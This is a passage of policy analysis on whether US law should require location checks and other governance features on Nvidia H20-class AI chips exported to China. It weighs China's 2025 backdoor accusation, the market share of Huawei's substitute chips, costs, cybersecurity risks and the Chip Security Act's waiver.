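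The department could also name the chips a rule covers. Few companies make data-centre accelerators, and each releases only a handful of models a year, so officials could examine every new model before its first export and publish the result. The words "substantially similar" in the June text would give them some basis for this. Without a published threshold, designers couldn't aim just below it, but exporters would have to wait for a decision and might lose sales to foreign rivals. Naming chips is probably the best available method for the few designs that a bandwidth test handles badly, such as those with large on-chip memories. For ordinary chips like the H20, a published bandwidth limit is quicker and harder to dispute.

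## Cost, security risk, China's reaction and substitute chips

A mandate for governance features could cover H20-class chips by using a bandwidth threshold. A location check would itself cost little, but it might push Chinese buyers towards other suppliers or give hackers a new way to attack the chips. China's government has already reacted once to the idea of tracking the H20, and that dispute is the closest thing to a test of such a mandate.

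### The backdoor dispute of July 2025

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government cleared the H20 for sale again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a system. The regulator also asked for supporting documents and based its demand on China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2025).

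The complaint drew on the American proposals. The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking on exported chips. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) interprets this as a reference to the Chip Security Act, introduced that May. The regulator also cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

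Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., issued a longer denial within a week, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He did not object to monitoring software that customers know about and control.

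Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending companies notices that discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work.

The US restriction had largely stopped H20 sales to China in April, so they could hardly fall after the summons, but they did not recover either. Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s there, according to Tang, and Hao Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market* reports that it ordered 300,000 from its manufacturer, TSMC, at the end of July. But in late August Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast of about $54 billion in revenue for the quarter. iDNES.cz's *Nvidia výrazně navýšila tržby i zisk, investoři mají přesto obavy* quotes an investor who was shocked by the omission.

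### Why the dispute doesn't isolate the effect of tracking

Beijing had clearly noticed the tracking proposals and was willing to use them against Nvidia. But it had other reasons to discourage the H20, some of which predated the Chip Security Act. According to Rhodium Group's July 2025 analysis *Back to the Future*, China's planning agency introduced energy-efficiency rules in 2024 that technically bar H20 installations.

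Washington had also restricted the chip and then relented within about three months, which is a good reason not to plan a data centre around it. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said the sales were meant to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. A government trying to reduce its dependence on that technology could object to this aim even if it had no fear of tracking.

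In September 2025 the same regulator told technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China. Chinese officials believed that domestic chips were now just as good, according to Ngày Nay's *Đằng sau lệnh cấm chip Nvidia của Trung Quốc*. That would be a reason to refuse an American chip with or without tracking.

The H200 is a much better chip than the H20, and the conditions on its 2026 export licences did not include a location check. China largely refused deliveries anyway, according to a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, Financial Express reports, while some 600,000 waited in Hong Kong. The comparison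 with the H20 is rough, because the Chip Security Act was before Congress throughout and Beijing may have suspected hidden tracking in the H200 too.

The dispute suggests that a mandate would weaken Nvidia's position in China. In 2025 the company could deny the accusation outright, but if US law required a location check, part of the accusation would be true. The dispute doesn't show how many sales Nvidia would lose under a mandate.

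### How much ground Chinese chips have gained

Chinese companies that dislike American tracking can buy from Huawei or another domestic maker, whose chips carry no American governance features. The United States would then lose the sale and learn nothing about where the replacement chip went. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, expects some buyers in other countries to switch to Chinese suppliers as well.

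Chinese chips have gained market share, but estimates differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives a count of chips for 2025 from the Chinese website Guancha. Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives a count for the first half of 2026 from the research firm IDC. ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов* gives estimates from the investment bank Bernstein, which for 2025 measure the value of sales.

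| Estimate of the Chinese market | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, chips shipped (Guancha) | 55% | 20% |
| 2025, value (Bernstein) | 40% | 40% |
| First half of 2026, chips shipped (IDC) | 34% | 28% |
| 2026 forecast if China gets no H200s (Bernstein) | 8% | 55–60% |
| 2026 forecast if it does (Bernstein) | 30–35% | 45–48% |

IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in that half-year, and Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to July 2026 were less than $890 million. IDC did not specify which models it counted or whether it included smuggled chips. If it did include them, Nvidia's legal share is well below 34%.

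According to IDC, Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, but other makers more than made up the difference, and the whole market grew by about 5%. Shipments of non-GPU chips rose by nearly 80%, which accounted for the growth. Many of these chips are designed for specific jobs such as running trained models, which is also what the H20 does best. But the figures count small and large chips equally, so they don't show whether the replacements do as much computing.

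### Whether they could match the H20

In July 2025, critics of H20 sales argued that Huawei couldn't make enough chips to replace the H20. Rhodium Group reported an internal US government estimate of 200,000 Huawei AI chips that year, while others projected 700,000 or more. Guancha's count is 812,000, which is closer to the higher estimate. However, Huawei had obtained some of its silicon from TSMC through front companies, and it may not be able to do so again.

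For decode, total memory bandwidth is a better measure than the number of chips. To match a million H20s, the 812,000 Huawei chips of 2025 would have needed an average of 4.9 TB/s each, slightly more than an H200 has. That is very unlikely. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, and at that rate, a full year's chips would need to average only 3.5 TB/s each, which the best Chinese chips might reach.

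Folha de Pernambuco's *China* describes Huawei's current Ascend 950 series as roughly comparable to the H200 by some metrics. The Ascend 950PR, which Huawei designed for prefill, probably isn't comparable in memory bandwidth. Cheaper chips such as the BI-V150 and the A910X, which Li and colleagues used for rollouts, have less than half the H20's bandwidth.

Huawei's chips compare better with the H20 in a busy data centre. Wu puts the Ascend 910C at 60% to 80% of an H100's inference performance, while an H20 under commercial load reaches a quarter to a third of it on DeepSeek's models. If Huawei's average chip were as good as the 910C, the 572,000 it shipped in six months would do at least as much of this work as a million H20s. This is only a rough estimate, because Wu gives no test conditions and Huawei also sells weaker chips.

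High-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in chips like the H20, may limit China more than processors do, and a shortage would hurt decode chips most. US rules restrict this memory when a supplier sells it separately. Rhodium Group notes that slow US action gave China time to stockpile it, but it is unclear how much of the stock is left. Each H20 comes with 96 GB attached, so a million would bring in 96 million GB that Chinese chipmakers would otherwise have to find.

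The claim that China can't match the H20's volume was therefore strong in mid-2025 but is weaker now. It is strongest for low-latency decoding and rollouts on simple tasks, where memory bandwidth matters most.

### Selling to keep Huawei out

The Trump administration argued that banning H20 sales would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. As Rhodium Group describes the argument, sales would deprive Huawei of customers and keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, and the United States could allow better chips as Huawei improved. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made a similar argument for the H200 in January 2026, saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

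Senior Democratic senators replied in July 2025 that H20s "give (China) capabilities that its domestically-developed chipsets cannot", as Tang reports. Rhodium Group added that the sales would relieve a shortage of inference capacity without weakening China's support for Huawei. Even Chinese companies that bought H20s would keep investing in domestic chips, in case Washington reversed its policy again. Beijing's handling of the H200 supports this view, because the government put domestic chips first even when a better American chip was available.

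Nvidia's main attraction for Chinese companies is CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Wu says that CUDA has more than 4 million users and that Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. Ngày Nay suggests that Alibaba and Tencent would probably keep buying Nvidia chips if regulators let them. A location check alone is unlikely to make such companies rewrite their software for other chips, so the larger risk is that Beijing would cite the check as a reason to ban the purchases.

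Losing the sale would defeat the purpose of a policy meant to keep Chinese developers on American chips, but it wouldn't matter to someone who wanted to refuse the sale anyway. Few sales are at stake for now because, according to Eastland, Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China.

The risk is different in countries that China would like to supply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that China can't yet meet world demand. It adds that location checks could help American sales abroad, because Washington would have less reason to block shipments to countries where smugglers operate. Both points are reasonable, but the first will weaken if Chinese production keeps growing.

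### What the features would cost

A software location check would be cheap on the H20 because the chip is a cut-down H100, and firmware written for one should need little change for the other. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a small team of software engineers built a prototype for the H100 in a few weeks from readily available software. A product that works reliably on a million chips would take much more testing, but its developers could spread that cost across all of Nvidia's Hopper chips.

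The highest estimate for the landmark servers was $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, that is $12.50 per chip per year, or about 0.1% of IFP's $12,000 price for an H20. Over five years, it comes to about 0.5%. If the check deterred more than one buyer in 200, Nvidia would lose more revenue than the servers cost over those five years. These figures exclude staff, record-keeping and the investigation of false alarms.

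New secure hardware would cost more. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns of extra components, higher power use and processing overhead, and argues that even a slight slowdown matters across a large fleet of chips. This concern is fair for a meter that monitors every operation, but much less serious for an occasional ping.

Nvidia is unlikely to redesign the H20's silicon now that it has moved on to newer generations. If it based a future H20-class chip on a flagship that already had secure circuits, the two chips would share the cost of designing them, which is an argument for putting any hardware feature in the flagship first.

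Huizenga's proposed June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to analyse the costs before issuing a rule. For later, stronger features, the department would also have to estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. That estimate matters more than the price of the feature, because a $12 check is worth having if disguising each smuggled chip takes thousands of dollars of laboratory work, but worth little if one piece of software can disguise them all.

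### H20s already installed

The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that a firmware update could let Nvidia locate chips it has already exported. This is probably technically feasible, but the chips' owner has to cooperate. Other features are harder to add after export, as the table shows.

| Feature | Can Nvidia add it to an installed H20? | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Needs no change to the chip | The owner and the local government must admit inspectors |
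| Location check by ping | Probably, through software or firmware | The owner must install it and let the chip reply |
| Metering with the chip's existing counters | Probably | The owner can tamper with the counters |
| Licence that expires | Perhaps, in a weak form | The owner can keep the old firmware |
| Secure circuits inside the chip | No | They have to be in the original design |

Nvidia could bundle a location check with updates that owners want, such as faster software or security fixes, but Chinese owners could stay on the old version. Disclosing the check would be more honest than hiding it, which is what Beijing accused Nvidia of in 2025, but would also make the check easier to refuse.

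The June text wouldn't help much either, because a chip already abroad would need a security mechanism only if it changed hands.

Nvidia sold $650 million worth of H20s outside China in the quarter before the summons, according to iDNES.cz, which is about 54,000 chips at IFP's price. A location check would be more useful on these than on the million or more in China, as long as the US restricts H20 exports to China. Their owners may also be more willing to install the check if they want to keep buying from Nvidia.

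### The cybersecurity objection

Any mechanism that answers outside messages gives attackers a new target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that American and allied customers use the same chips, so a flaw could reveal the location of sensitive government or military systems. Such flaws could remain in older chips for years. If the mechanism could also disable the chip, an attacker might be able to use it to shut down hospital systems and other critical services, which could endanger lives.

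The H20 may not avoid this problem, even though few Americans have any reason to own one. If the H20 and H100 share firmware, a flaw that Chinese researchers find in one could be used against the other. Adding the feature to the H20 would give those researchers plenty of chips in which to look for flaws.

Both the center and Nvidia cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone used it.

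The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip needed special hardware and exposed the contents of messages. A location check could be a software update that reveals only where a chip is, to within about 50 miles. It could use Nvidia's existing secure channel for attestation and wouldn't need access to the customer's models or data. This is a good answer for a simple ping, because a server that can only request a chip's signature on a random number is far less dangerous than one that can switch the chip off.

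The fund is less convincing about who would hold the data. It argues that location records would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion, but the June text also allows the Commerce Department to keep its own register of chips. That register would be a tempting target for foreign spies even if the chips were perfectly secure.

Fuller monitoring software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could leak more than chips' locations, because data on how heavily customers use the chips can reveal a training run. Reber defended such software in 2025 on the grounds that customers controlled it. Nvidia's plan to require foreign neoclouds to run it weakens that defence, although these customers would at least know they were running it.

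The warning about kill switches applies better to the bill's first Senate version, which directed officials to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. The June text omits that instruction. It also doesn't direct the department to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and it makes confidentiality and cybersecurity a priority when the department considers stronger features. These provisions reduce the risk, but the remaining risk would depend largely on how well Nvidia and other chipmakers wrote the software.

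China's data laws may be another obstacle, since the regulator based its 2025 summons partly on them. The June text asks the department to explain how its rules would work in countries that restrict sending data abroad, and to be flexible where necessary. Inspections could replace pings there, but the Chinese government would have to admit the inspectors.

### The waiver for foreign competition

The June text also provides for the possibility that foreign chips undercut American ones. The Commerce Secretary would have to assess foreign competition every year, and could waive any of the bill's requirements after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary would first have to determine that:

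- the security mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- requiring them is inconsistent with US national security interests;
- the department's other export-control powers have not dealt adequately with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips that escape the requirements.

Congress would get at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis. Lost sales alone would therefore not justify a waiver.

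The text doesn't define "sufficient volume" or specify where the foreign chips have to be. Huawei's 572,000 chips in six months might be enough if the Chinese market counts. It would be harder to argue that the volume is sufficient for Malaysia if China can't yet supply many chips abroad.

The provision also fits the H20 poorly because it counts only "covered" chips as foreign competitors, and that category is defined mainly by computing speed. A Chinese chip with slow arithmetic and very fast memory would be the H20's closest substitute, but it might not count unless the department judged it similar enough to the listed chips.

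The administration would have considerable discretion over all this. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the administration had engaged with lawmakers on the three chip bills but had not endorsed them. A Commerce Secretary who wanted more chips sold to China could use the waiver to drop the features, though any export licence requirement would remain.
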